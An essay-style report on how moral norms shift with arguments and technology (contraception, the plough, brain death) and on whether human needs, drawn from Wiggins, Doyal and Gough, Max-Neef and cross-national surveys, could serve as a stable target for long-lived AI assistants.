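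In *The Surprising Science of Moral Growth*, the psychologist Dahl argues that people usually change their moral views for reasons and not out of selfishness. That may be true of most changes, but Thomas Jefferson's case suggests that moral reasons aren't always enough to change what people do. Dahl notes that Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence and said he opposed slavery, yet enslaved hundreds of people and gave up trying to abolish it. Jefferson already accepted the reasons against slavery, but acting on them would have cost him much of his wealth.

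Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery, in 1981. Over two centuries, the law on slavery moved in the direction that concerns about harm and liberty would favour. But a single case cannot establish a general law of moral progress, especially one chosen because its outcome is famous. An assistant built in Virginia in 1782 to follow the trend of the day would have predicted emancipation within a few decades, but it took more than eighty years.

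### Fixed concerns and changing norms

These cases suggest that people can keep a moral concern while changing the norms they derive from it. In moral argument theory, the concern even drives the change. The norm changes in the model because liberals and conservatives keep responding to the same kinds of argument, not because anyone comes to care more about fairness.

New facts can also change a person's moral judgment without changing the concern behind it. Dahl reports that young children say hitting is wrong because it hurts, and that they tend to judge it differently when it doesn't. If Frank learns that the gay colleague he wants dismissed is no danger to anyone, his wish to protect people gives him some reason to tear up his letter.

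Eriksson and colleagues also found this pattern across cultures. Societies that put more weight on individualizing concerns agreed closely with the others about which behaviour was vulgar (a correlation of .96) and which was inconsiderate (.92), but differed in how much each concern mattered. These weights may also change over time. Democracy Digest reports the World Values Survey's view that people everywhere want free choice, but give it lower priority if they grew up unsure of survival. An assistant could therefore be wrong to treat a concern's importance as permanent, even if the concern itself is.

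This apparent stability could be an artefact of describing concerns so broadly. Almost everyone agrees that compassion is good, so that agreement has little room to rise, whereas acceptance of homosexuality could rise a long way. Broad terms can also hide reversals in what people believe. In 1950 many Americans thought that tolerating homosexuality would harm children, and many now think that intolerance harms them. Both views express a concern about harm, but if they share nothing else, engineers learn very little from knowing that the concern has lasted.

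The 33-issue test is some evidence that "harm" and "fairness" do not support every norm equally well. If they did, people's ratings of the arguments would not have predicted which opinions gained ground, and the theory could not have failed on immigrants' rights. However, the people who rated the arguments were living after most of the change and may have learned from it which arguments sounded convincing. A fairer test would use ratings from before the change. Talhelm suggests asking survey questions of language models trained only on historical texts. Researchers could ask a model trained on texts from before 1950 which arguments support accepting homosexuality and which support condemning it.

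If the model gave roughly the same answers as people today, concerns about harm and fairness would have supported today's norms all along, and engineers could have used them to anticipate some of the change. If it linked harm and fairness mostly to condemnation, the arguments must have changed, and no one could have predicted the new norms from those concerns alone. The second result is a real possibility, because the Senate's report on gay federal employees presented them as a danger. An assistant that learned about harm from such documents could have kept trying to prevent harm for decades and still helped Frank write his letter, until someone gave it better evidence about who was being harmed.

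## How technology changes what people value

An invention can change how much money, effort or risk an act involves, who can do it and whom it harms, and people often revise their moral views afterwards. Moral argument theory explains changes in norms that happen without any change in technology. The values most likely to change because of technology are probably those that people hold mainly because of a scarcity, burden or social role that technology can remove. The evidence is strongest for norms about sex and about women's work, though researchers still dispute how much technology contributed to those changes. For most other values, the support for this claim comes from argument rather than empirical evidence.

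### Six mechanisms in three domains

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) discusses Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy of six mechanisms by which technology changes what people value. The taxonomy groups them by whether a technology affects people's decisions, relationships or perceptions.

A technology can affect people's decisions by changing which options they have. The mechanical ventilator let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, so they had to decide whether they should. A technology can also change how difficult or risky an existing option is. People could always insult strangers, but anonymous online accounts made it much safer.

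Technology can change values in the relational domain through three mechanisms. It can make new relationships possible, as when a gay teenager in a conservative village finds friends online. It can change what people expect of each other. A washing machine makes each load of laundry quicker, for example, but the family may start to expect a clean shirt every day. Technology can also change who has power over whom. A bystander with a phone can record a police officer's violence, but a government can use cameras to watch its citizens.

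In the perceptual domain, technology changes values through one mechanism, by giving people new information and new ways of picturing things. Ultrasound, for example, lets expectant parents see a fetus as a separate being and as a possible patient. The moral effect depends on what they believed before. Parents who already thought a fetus deserved protection may become surer of it, while others may come to see pregnancy as something to test and make choices about.

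The taxonomy covers changes in what people believe and do, and leaves open whether those changes are improvements.

### How a new concept changed the rules about death

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink reply that the taxonomy leaves out moral concepts, which determine what people conclude from a new option or a new picture. Their main example is brain death. Before ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped, so doctors rarely had to decide which event was death. With a ventilator, breathing and heartbeat could continue after the brain had stopped working. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes the resulting "normative disorientation" among clinicians and relatives, because the patients seemed dead by one measure and alive by another.

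In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published a report on how to define brain death, and the concept spread. Because a brain-dead patient now counted as dead, doctors could justify switching off the ventilator, or taking organs for transplant while the heart was still beating, without abandoning the prohibition on killing. The ventilator had created the choice of whether to keep these patients' hearts beating, but it was the new concept that persuaded many people that stopping was permissible.

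Hopster and colleagues distinguish three versions of their thesis. The weak version is that concepts often shape the moral effects of technology. The moderate version is that they always do, because a moral change must involve a change in how people apply concepts such as "duty" or "permissible". The strong version is that every moral change also requires a new or altered concept. They find the moderate version plausible, but it is partly true by definition. If people merely start answering messages faster, this is not a moral change under the moderate version until they think they have a duty to do so.

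People's concepts can also keep their moral views from changing. If they insist that only humans can be moral agents, they will not blame a robot, however advanced it becomes.

A rule used to anchor an AI system can keep its wording while its application changes. Suppose engineers in 1950 had given an AI assistant the rule that no one may take a vital organ from a living patient. If the assistant kept the 1950 meaning of "living", it would later have refused to help arrange a heart transplant from a brain-dead donor, but it would have helped if it had adopted the new meaning. The engineers would have had to decide in advance who could redefine the word, and on what grounds.

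### The pill and sexual norms

Contraception is the standard example of a technology that changed a norm, in this case the norm against sex before marriage, by reducing a risk. A couple who regularly have sex without contraception have about an 85 percent chance of a pregnancy within a year, compared with about 7 percent for a couple who use the pill with ordinary lapses. If those chances stayed constant, the risk over a two-year courtship would be about 98 percent without contraception and 14 percent with the pill. A mother in 1950 who told her daughter to wait until marriage was warning her about a real danger, whatever else she believed about sex.

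*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) presents the pill as one of four cases in which technology contributed to a large moral change. When the pill became available in the early 1960s, about 30 million people worldwide used some form of contraception. By the mid-1990s, about 900 million did. The share of Americans who thought premarital sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 55 percent in the 2010s.

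These figures cannot show how much of the change the pill caused. Sexual norms had already loosened among young people in the 1920s, forty years before the pill, although some scholars credit earlier contraceptives. Women were also taking more paid jobs, and people were becoming more individualistic. Moral views also influenced the technology. Margaret Sanger, who campaigned for women's access to birth control, and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped fund the research that produced the pill. A better test would compare similar places that gained access to the pill at different times.

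The pill may also have changed which arguments people found convincing. When premarital sex often led to unwanted pregnancy, its critics could appeal to harm. With reliable contraception, they had to rely more on appeals to purity and authority, which persuade fewer people. Similarly, Hopster and colleagues argue that once most couples were having sex without intending to have children, it became harder to object to homosexuality on the grounds that sex was legitimate only if it could produce children. This is a plausible way for an easier and safer option to become acceptable, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

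Chastity also lost importance as a virtue, and not only as a precaution against pregnancy.

### The plough and women's work

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested whether a much older technology, the plough, still affects what people think women should do. Ester Boserup had proposed in 1970 that the plough made farming men's work. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes upper-body strength and is hard to do while watching small children. Hoeing is easier to interrupt. In her account, women in plough societies therefore worked mostly at home, people came to think of this as women's natural place, and the belief persisted after they stopped farming.

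The economists began with anthropologists' records of 1,156 ethnic groups, 159 of which had the plough before they industrialised. Women in those groups did less of the farm work, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. The economists then matched 7,612 languages spoken today to the ethnic groups in the records, and estimated what share of each country's people had ancestors who used the plough. They fitted this equation:

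outcome = α + β × plough share + effects of other characteristics + error

The other characteristics included climate, land quality, earlier political and economic development, and present income. β is the expected difference between a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough and an otherwise similar country where no one's did. For women's participation in the labour force, β was −12.4 percentage points. The share of people whose ancestors used the plough is 0.87 in Vietnam and 0.34 in the Philippines, so the equation predicts that women's participation is about 6.6 points lower in Vietnam if the two countries are otherwise alike.

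| People compared | Outcome | Difference linked to the plough |
|---|---|---|
| 165 countries | Women in the labour force | −12.4 points |
| 123 countries | Firms with a woman among the owners | −15.2 points |
| 144 countries | Seats in parliament held by women | −4.8 points |
| Districts within 78 countries | Women in the labour force | −0.2 points (no clear effect) |
| Ethnic groups within districts of 8 countries | Women in the labour force | −4.0 points |
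| Daughters of immigrants to the United States, both parents from one country | Women in the labour force | −6.2 points |

The effect is smaller within countries than between them. It nearly disappears in the comparison of districts, perhaps because a woman's district doesn't reliably indicate her ancestry. Alesina and colleagues found a difference of 4 points when they used census data that recorded each woman's ethnic group.

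The causation may run the other way, since societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used data on which crops people's ancestral land could support. Ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye than for millet and sorghum. If the crops the land suits affect women's work today only through the plough, researchers can use them to isolate the plough's effect. This method gave a larger estimated effect, −21.6 points.

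However, a standard check of that assumption failed for women's participation in the labour force. Land suited to millet and sorghum had no clear link with plough use, yet women's participation was about 19 points higher in countries whose people came from such land. Something else about those places probably affects women's work. The economists caution against taking the assumption for granted.

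The results for immigrants' daughters are evidence that families pass on beliefs, because these women grew up with the same American laws and job market. But people who emigrate are not typical of their home country, and some of their children grow up in neighbourhoods that keep its customs.

Later work supports the link between plough use and gender inequality across countries more than the explanation for it. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that the link held for other measures of inequality and after accounting for similarities between neighbouring countries. Plough use had no detectable effect on men's participation in the labour force, so the link does not simply reflect fewer people working. But the estimates for immigrants' children became much less precise when Vu allowed culture to persist more strongly in some countries than in others.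 A machine-learning reanalysis by Baiardi and Naghi found a larger effect than the original study, according to FORRT's replication entry *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. *Persistence* (2023) reviews seven studies of how ancestors' values and experiences affect their descendants, and finds "moderate evidence" of long-term effects.

Even if the whole effect is causal, it is modest. Plough use accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between countries in women's labour force participation. Alesina and colleagues note that among American women aged 35 to 44, participation rose from 25 to 46 percent between 1950 and 1970. That 21-point rise is larger than the estimated difference between a country with a full plough heritage and one with none. A norm may therefore outlast the technology behind it by centuries and still weaken within one person's working life.

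### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris makes the much broader claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy favours some values over others. Foragers move often and can store little, so they tend to reject large differences in rank and wealth, although they tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies depend on organised, heavy labour and favour deference to rulers, landowners and husbands. Fossil-fuel societies depend less on muscle and more on educated, mobile workers, and they mostly reject hierarchies of rank and sex, accept some inequality of wealth and condemn violence. Morris estimates that daily energy use per person was about 30,000 kilocalories in ancient Rome and is about 230,000 in the modern United States.

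Morris's book also contains replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that the dominant values of an age may be the ones its ruling class needs. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, doubts that such broad categories can capture how people lived. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to modern values if the civilization that supports them collapsed.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold, and argues that Morris explains only the first. She adds that values work only because people believe they are more than useful. A farmer who thought obedience only helped the harvest would have no reason to obey when it didn't help. This is a strong objection to treating Morris's theory as a guide to what is right, but the theory could still predict what people will come to believe.

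Morris's theory that the way a society produces its energy shapes its values is too coarse for most predictions. It classes hoe-using and plough-using societies together as farmers, yet they seem to have differed over women's work. Saudi Arabia grew rich on oil decades before it let women drive. And because industry spread from a few countries, industrial societies are not independent tests of the theory. Still, if Morris is even partly right, some of the present support for equality between men and women comes from how people produce their energy. Engineers who want an AI system to protect that equality should not count on it staying popular.

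### Four things that can happen to a value

Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that new technologies disrupt morality partly by making people unsure what is right. In a separate account, van de Poel and Kudina draw on the philosopher John Dewey and treat values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience and use to judge situations. A technology can create a situation that people cannot clearly judge with their existing values. They may then apply those values in a new way, revise them or develop a new one.

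A value's priority can change while its meaning stays the same. Many people who now care little about chastity still understand the word as their grandparents did.

A value's meaning can also change. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, worried by newspapers and new portable cameras, defended privacy as a right to be let alone. Today people also use "privacy" to mean control over their personal data, including data they shared willingly.

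Technology can also change who or what a value covers. Hopster and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which nearly a third of Americans thought animals should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production in Europe and North America has been rising since the 1960s. They suggest that meat grown from cells could help close this gap between belief and practice, because people find it easier to condemn a practice once they have an acceptable alternative.

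Finally, a new value can appear. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, people increasingly appealed to "reproductive autonomy", which some countries now protect in law. This may be a new value or just freedom applied to a new setting, depending on how broadly one describes freedom.

An assistant with a fixed list of values could handle a change in priority by adjusting the weight it gives each value. If the meaning or scope of a value changed, developers would have to revise its entry. A new value would be missing from the list, and the assistant might misclassify users' concern for it as a passing preference.

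### A test of exposure to technology

These cases suggest a test that designers could apply before anchoring a system to a value. They would first identify why people hold the value, then ask whether it depends on a scarcity, a cost or a social role that technology could remove. If it does, they would ask which reasons for holding the value would remain.

Duelling shows how a social role can disappear. Fighting with swords took training that few men outside the aristocracy had, so a duel displayed rank as well as courage. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols let businessmen and tradesmen take part, which made duelling less useful as a mark of a gentleman and contributed to its decline in Britain. The historian whose data they use rejects this explanation, because the great majority of duellists were still gentlemen.

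The test cannot predict when a value will change, because a norm may survive long after its original purpose has gone, as the plough example suggests. An exposed value does not always decline, because people may care more about something once technology threatens it.

| Value | What technology can change | Exposure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chastity | Risk of pregnancy and disease | High | Survey trends; cause disputed |
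| Hard work | Need for human labour | High as a duty, lower as an achievement | Mostly argument |
| Privacy | Cost of watching people | High for its meaning, low for its core | Historical cases and argument |
| Truth | Cost of finding out what is true | Moderate, mainly in its priority | Argument |
| Close relationships | Dependence on family for income and care | High for particular forms, low for the core | Argument and some survey evidence |
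| Freedom from pain | Amount of pain people must bear | Low | Argument and some history |

The best evidence that technology can change a value is for chastity, but even chastity is only partly vulnerable. In the 2010s, after half a century of the pill, only 55 percent of Americans said that premarital sex was "not wrong at all". Some people have religious reasons for chastity, which contraception cannot remove.

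Hard work is a duty partly because someone has to grow the food and earn the rent. If machines did nearly all of that, someone who didn't work would no longer be living off their neighbours' effort, and the main complaint against them would weaken. People might still admire the effort it takes to learn the violin. But people may also invent new duties when old ones become easy. Some researchers argue that the washing machine raised standards of cleanliness and left women with as much housework as before.

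For most of history, the difficulty of watching people protected their privacy. Cameras, phones and software have made watching much easier, but they haven't removed the reasons for wanting privacy. A gay man in 1950 needed to keep his letters from his employer because he could lose his job, and easier surveillance would only have increased the danger. His need would have shrunk if his employer had stopped caring that he was gay, but that would have been a social change rather than a technical one. Even then, he would have had other reasons to want privacy, such as being able to make mistakes unobserved.

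Technology can make truth harder to find, through convincing fakes and the volume of material online. People might respond by valuing reliable sources more, or by settling for beliefs that reassure them or please their friends. People still need accurate beliefs to reach their goals, so truth should stay important wherever mistakes have serious consequences. It is more likely to lose importance on subjects such as distant politics, where a person can be wrong for years without suffering for it.

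Families have long provided income, nursing and care in old age. Pensions, hospitals and machines can take over much of this, so arrangements such as several generations sharing a house may become less common. But being loved by someone is different from receiving the services that person provides. People in countries with very different levels of technology rank benevolence highly in surveys, which is some evidence that close relationships matter to people even where they depend on them less. Most of these surveys date from the 1990s, however, before anyone could talk at length with an artificial companion. Theorists disagree about whether a robot could be a real friend or only a convenient substitute.

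Freedom from pain seems the least exposed to technological change of the six values, because severe pain is bad for the person who feels it whatever the economy or household is like. When ether and chloroform came into use in the 1840s, some doctors defended pain in childbirth as natural or useful. Most people stopped believing this once pain was avoidable, which suggests that technology changed the value they placed on enduring pain. A perfect painkiller would give people less reason to think about pain, but they would object as strongly as ever if someone took it away.

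## Human needs as a fixed target

Severe pain is bad for people whatever they believe about it, and theorists of need make much the same claim about hunger, illness and isolation. If they are right, engineers could make human needs an assistant's fixed target and expect that target to stay right for decades. Such a target would protect people who have learned to expect very little, which is its greatest advantage over a target based on wants. But knowing what people need answers only a small share of the questions they bring to an assistant, and how people meet their needs changes over time.

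### What makes something a need

Wiggins separates two uses of the word "need". Ruth needs to leave home by eight only because she wants to catch the 8:15 bus. She needs food in the stronger sense that going without it would harm her in every realistic and morally acceptable course of events over a given period. The length of the period matters. A nurse in a town without buses may need a car this month, but the town could start a bus service within ten years, so Wiggins would call her need for a car less "entrenched" than her need for food. Engineers building a long-lived assistant should be interested in the most entrenched needs.

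This account depends on what counts as harm. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), define serious harm as damage to a person's ability to take part in the life of their society. They identify two basic needs, health and autonomy, because taking part in any society requires both. By autonomy they mean the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. They add eleven intermediate needs that support health and autonomy everywhere, including clean water, housing, a secure childhood, close relationships and basic education.

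The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef lists nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He distinguishes these from satisfiers, the goods, practices and institutions through which people meet them. He holds that the needs are the same in every culture and period, and that only the satisfiers change. Even food and shelter are satisfiers, because they serve the need for subsistence. One satisfier can serve several needs, as breastfeeding gives a baby food, protection and affection. Others fail to meet the need they are meant to serve, as censorship can when a government defends it as protection but it leaves people less free, less informed and no safer.

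### Three lists compared

The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943 that people have five kinds of need, and that the lower ones usually dominate until people have largely met them. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan name three psychological needs in their self-determination theory. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, which are things people must have a real opportunity to do or be to live with dignity.

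| What a person must have | Maslow | Self-determination theory | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, health and shelter | Physiological needs | Outside the theory | Life; bodily health |
| Safety from violence | Safety | Outside the theory | Bodily integrity |
| Close relationships | Love and belonging | Relatedness | Affiliation; emotions |
| Ability to do things well | Part of esteem | Competence | Partly: senses, imagination and thought |
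| A say in one's own life | Part of esteem | Autonomy | Practical reason; control over one's environment |
| Respect | Esteem | No separate need | Part of affiliation |
| Realising one's potential | Self-actualization | No separate need | No single equivalent |
| Play; contact with nature | Not listed | Not listed | Play; other species |

All three lists include close relationships. They also overlap on competence and autonomy, though Maslow treats these as parts of esteem. Self-determination theory leaves out food and safety only because it is a theory of psychological needs. The agreement is some evidence for these shared needs because the methods differed. Maslow drew on clinical work, Deci and Ryan on experiments and questionnaires, and Nussbaum on moral argument. But all four are Americans who worked in the twentieth century, so their agreement cannot show what people elsewhere would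 have listed. Kermavnar, Avsec and colleagues (2024) also reviewed questionnaires on psychological needs and found that researchers are inconsistent in which needs they list and how they measure them.

### Evidence from many countries

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. People said whether they had lacked money for food or shelter, felt safe walking at night, had someone to count on, felt respected, used their abilities and chose how to spend their time. They also rated their lives on a ladder from the worst to the best possible, and reported how they had felt the day before.

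People who had met more of their needs reported greater well-being in every region of the world. Meeting basic needs such as food was most strongly linked to how people rated their lives on the ladder, while good relationships and respect were most strongly linked to positive feelings. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was largely correct, except that people could report good relationships and self-actualization before they had fully met their basic needs. An assistant that strictly followed Maslow's order might therefore neglect a hungry person's friendships, which also matter to that person.

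The measure of well-being affects these results. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* covers 162 countries and finds that Denmark, Finland and Switzerland led the world on Cantril's ladder but came 13th, 22nd and 12th on a broader score for flourishing. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* reports that a simple question about satisfaction with life tracks flourishing better than the ladder. With a different measure, Tay and Diener might have found basic needs less important relative to relationships.

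Their study also leaves open whether needs matter to people who do not value them. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, tested this directly. They first asked about 680 students in Belgium and China how far they had met their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, and how important each need was to them. They then fitted a model of this form:

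well-being = a + b × satisfaction + c × importance + d × (satisfaction × importance) + error

If people benefit only from meeting the needs they value, d should be well above zero. The estimates were .01 for autonomy, .05 for relatedness and −.02 for competence, none distinguishable from zero. For autonomy, b was about .36, so meeting the need was linked to nearly the same gain for students one standard deviation below average on importance (.35) as for those one standard deviation above (.37).

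This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone in the study seems to have disregarded the needs. Average importance ratings ran from 3.93 to 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a student well below average might still have called autonomy fairly important. The Chinese questions on autonomy also had low reliability (.47 for satisfaction and .41 for importance), which makes a real difference harder to detect. Relatedness had no separate link with well-being once the model included the other two needs.

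A second study used better questions and covered 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Chen and colleagues used half of the sample to develop the questionnaire and the other half to test their predictions. Satisfying each need went with greater vitality, and frustrating each need went with more symptoms of depression, even after accounting for income, health and satisfaction with money. They found no reliable differences in these links between the four countries, but some of the groups had fewer than 150 students per country, so they could have missed moderate differences. Everyone answered only once, so depression may have made students feel less competent, rather than the reverse. One statement used to measure frustrated competence, about feeling like a failure over one's mistakes, is also close to a symptom of depression.

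The largest study of this kind, *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), measures flourishing rather than needs. It surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries. Participants answered twelve questions on a scale from 0 to 10, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Average scores ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, with 7.11 in the United States.

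In every country with data, adults who had been abused as children reported lower flourishing, by 0.34 points on average. The links with employment and marriage varied more between countries. Employed people scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed people in the United States but only 0.09 points higher in Kenya. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. This pattern roughly fits Max-Neef's distinction, if safety in childhood is a need everywhere while jobs and marriages are satisfiers whose importance depends on the society. But the survey did not test that explanation, and the researchers warn that people in different countries may interpret the questions and the scale differently.

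An average can also hide a serious unmet need. Someone who constantly worries about rent and food, scoring 0 on both financial questions, would still average 7.5 (90 ÷ 12) if they gave a 9 to the other ten. That is above the American average. An assistant instructed to raise this score could work on the person's sense of purpose and leave their rent unpaid. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in life, so the parts of flourishing do not always rise together.

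Later rounds may allow better tests. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study has added mainland China and asked participants how much they value several parts of flourishing. Researchers could now repeat Chen and colleagues' test with far more people, including many who never went to university. But only 62 percent of participants took part in the second round, and only 23.5 percent in Hong Kong. If people who were struggling were more likely to drop out, the harm from unmet needs will look smaller than it is.

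### The argument for needs

The case for a target based on needs can be set out in four steps:

1. Human needs persist while values, norms and preferences change.
2. Unmet needs harm people whatever they believe or want.
3. A system that will serve people for decades should rest on what persists.
4. Therefore, its target should be human needs.

The first premise is very secure for physical needs, since people have always needed food and water. It is less secure for psychological needs, because the surveys compare countries over only a few years and there are no measurements of needs such as autonomy from the distant past. Even Max-Neef thought that the needs for identity and freedom arose later in human evolution than the others, and that a tenth need, for transcendence, might one day become universal.

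The second premise is also most convincing for the body. Sailors died of scurvy for centuries before chemists identified vitamin C, and no belief about the disease could replace the vitamin. But beliefs can affect whether some psychological conditions are harmful. A hermit who lives alone to be closer to God may thrive in a solitude that would harm a prisoner. Self-determination theory can explain the difference, because the hermit chose to be alone and may feel close to God. If so, the need is for connection in some form, and an assistant could not tell whether someone had met it by counting their visitors.

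Defending the third premise requires a reason why engineers should not just update the system as people change. One reason is that they may update it badly, or let it learn from a period in which most people hold cruel views. Needs are safer than values because a value can last for centuries and still be a prejudice, while a person who lacks something they need comes to harm by definition. But one person's need does not always justify what it would take to meet it. A man with failing kidneys needs a transplant, but his neighbour is entitled to refuse him a kidney.

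The conclusion is too strong. The premises support including needs in the target, but they don't show that the target should include nothing else. Ruth's great-granddaughter could have good health, close friends and a secure home without having the wedding she wants. An assistant that aimed only to meet her needs would have little reason to help her plan it.

### People who learn to want little

The advantage of targeting needs rather than wants is clearest when people's wants have adapted to deprivation. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

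In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen discusses a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows called themselves ill or in indifferent health. Sen saw no sign that the widows were healthier. Many had probably come to regard poor health as normal for a woman in their position, and some may also have been reluctant to complain to an official. In either case, an assistant that relied on what people told it would have mistakenly sent most of its help to the men.

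Nussbaum describes women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not seem angry about it until a government programme taught them about their situation, and then they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. They had needed clean water all along, but an assistant that learned only from their earlier requests would have found no reason to mention it.

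Chen and colleagues' results may show a milder version of this. In their first study, students who had met a need less fully rated it less important, with correlations between .33 and .53. In the second, students who had met a need less fully wanted more of it. The researchers suggest that people at first crave what they lack, but may stop valuing it if the lack lasts long enough. This fits both results, but so does the simpler idea that people who care about friendship make more friends.

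An assistant should be careful about calling someone's preferences adaptive. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that women who accept unfair arrangements are often making the best of poor options and know what they are giving up. Ruth's lack of interest in paid work in 1950 may be adaptive, but she may have concluded that her husband would make her life miserable if she took a job, or she may just prefer to be at home. A need theorist who dismissed every such preference as adaptive could never discover a mistake in the list of needs. Instead of assuming that Ruth's preference is adaptive, the assistant could tell her about work she could do, help her find out what it would pay, and see whether her preference changed once she had a realistic option.

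### Changing satisfiers and hard choices

Even if human needs stay the same, their satisfiers, the things people use to meet them, change over time. In 1950 an American could look for work with a newspaper, but today most applicants need internet access. An assistant with a fixed list of satisfiers would soon be out of date, so developers would have to let it learn new ones.

The assistant could have learned seriously harmful ways to meet a need. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association published a manual that classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, a classification it kept until 1973. If the engineers of 1950 had anchored their assistant to the need for health, and a young man told it that he was attracted to men, it might well have recommended treatment, which at the time could include electric shocks. His need for health was real, but the treatment would have injured him. Max-Neef's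 scheme has a category for satisfiers like this, which destroy what they claim to protect.

The assistant could still have discovered its mistake. If its target was the young man's health and relationships, his depression after the treatment would have been evidence against the treatment, and so would the lives of gay men who were content without it. An assistant anchored to the norm against homosexuality would have had no reason to consider this evidence. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep the need fixed while leaving every claim about how to meet it open to correction, including experts' claims.

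Needs can also conflict. Suppose Ruth, at eighty, can afford either a hearing aid, which would let her follow her friends' conversation, or a walk-in shower, which would make a fall less likely. Most lists of needs include both health and close relationships. Maslow's order puts the shower first. Tay and Diener's results give some reason to doubt that order, because meeting one need was linked to well-being largely regardless of whether people had met the others.

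Need theorists can reply that their accounts offer more than a list. Wiggins asks how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come. Doyal and Gough look for the level of each intermediate need above which more no longer improves health or autonomy. If Ruth already sees her friends daily and hears them well enough, she has less to gain from a hearing aid. These tests narrow the choice, but they don't determine how much loneliness would outweigh a broken hip. They also don't help with requests that involve no need, such as a request for help choosing between two novels to read on holiday.

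### Autonomy and paternalism

Critics describe autonomy as Western more often than any other need. Some psychologists argue that acting independently benefits people more in the United States, where others admire it, than in East Asia. Chen and colleagues reply that these psychologists confuse autonomy with independence. In self-determination theory, people are autonomous when they act willingly. A student who gladly follows her parents' career advice is autonomous, but she may not be if they push her to decide for herself. The researchers dropped statements about having "a real say" and doing things "my own way" from their questionnaire, partly because Chinese students may have thought they were about independence.

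This definition makes autonomy easier to find across cultures but also less demanding. A wife who was raised to obey her husband, and does so gladly, is acting willingly. Doyal and Gough would ask whether she can also question the rules she grew up with and has a real chance to change them. An assistant that protected only willingness would leave her as she is, while one that protected this more critical kind of autonomy might encourage her to reconsider. Because the evidence from four countries concerns willingness, engineers who want the stronger version would have to defend it with moral arguments.

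Autonomy also matters because an assistant that aims at what people need may have reason to act against their wishes, which invites the charge of paternalism. For example, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion even though she will probably die without it. She needs the blood by any of these definitions, but in many countries doctors must respect the refusal of an adult who understands the consequences. Most people would be horrified by an assistant that tricked her into accepting the transfusion.

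Nussbaum's answer is to aim at capabilities. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting has the option to eat. In her view, a government owes its citizens that option, whether or not they use it. An assistant built on this principle would make sure that the patient could have the transfusion and understood the consequences of refusing it, then leave the decision to her. Another reply is that autonomy is itself a need, so overriding her refusal would also harm her. That is true, but it does not show that this harm is worse than death. The reason to respect her refusal seems to be her right to decide, which a list of needs does not fully capture.

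The capability approach works less well for people who cannot yet decide for themselves. A four-year-old with an infection needs the antibiotic, not just the opportunity to take it. An AI assistant for a family would therefore have to treat the same need differently depending on whether the family member can decide for themselves.

### People whose needs change

Humans need vitamin C in their food because their distant ancestors lost the working gene that lets most mammals make it. If doctors could restore the gene, the people they treated would no longer need vitamin C in their diet. More radical changes might remove the need for sleep or company, and a digital copy of a person, if such a thing were possible, would need electricity instead of food.

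Wiggins's account allows for this, because what people need depends on what would harm them as they are. The engineers could fix the general rule that people must have what they need to avoid serious harm, and let the list of needs follow from facts about each person. But the rule then depends almost entirely on what counts as harm. If an operation stopped Ruth from ever feeling lonely, she might be content with no friends at all. It would take a judgment about values, not a study of her well-being, to decide whether she had lost a need or suffered a loss she could no longer feel.

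### Flourishing as users define it

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes AI systems that actively support human flourishing while remaining safe. Users and communities would decide what flourishing means for them. One user might want a system that only follows instructions, while another might authorise the system to hold them to their long-term goals.

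The group shares need theorists' distrust of wants. They point out that people may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, and that training on preferences rewards both. But they argue that well-being "cannot be treated as fixed or universal", partly because what helps a child differs from what helps an adult, and what helps people in scarcity may not help them in abundance. These examples show that satisfiers and priorities change, but not that needs do, since a child and an adult both need safety and affection but get them in different ways.

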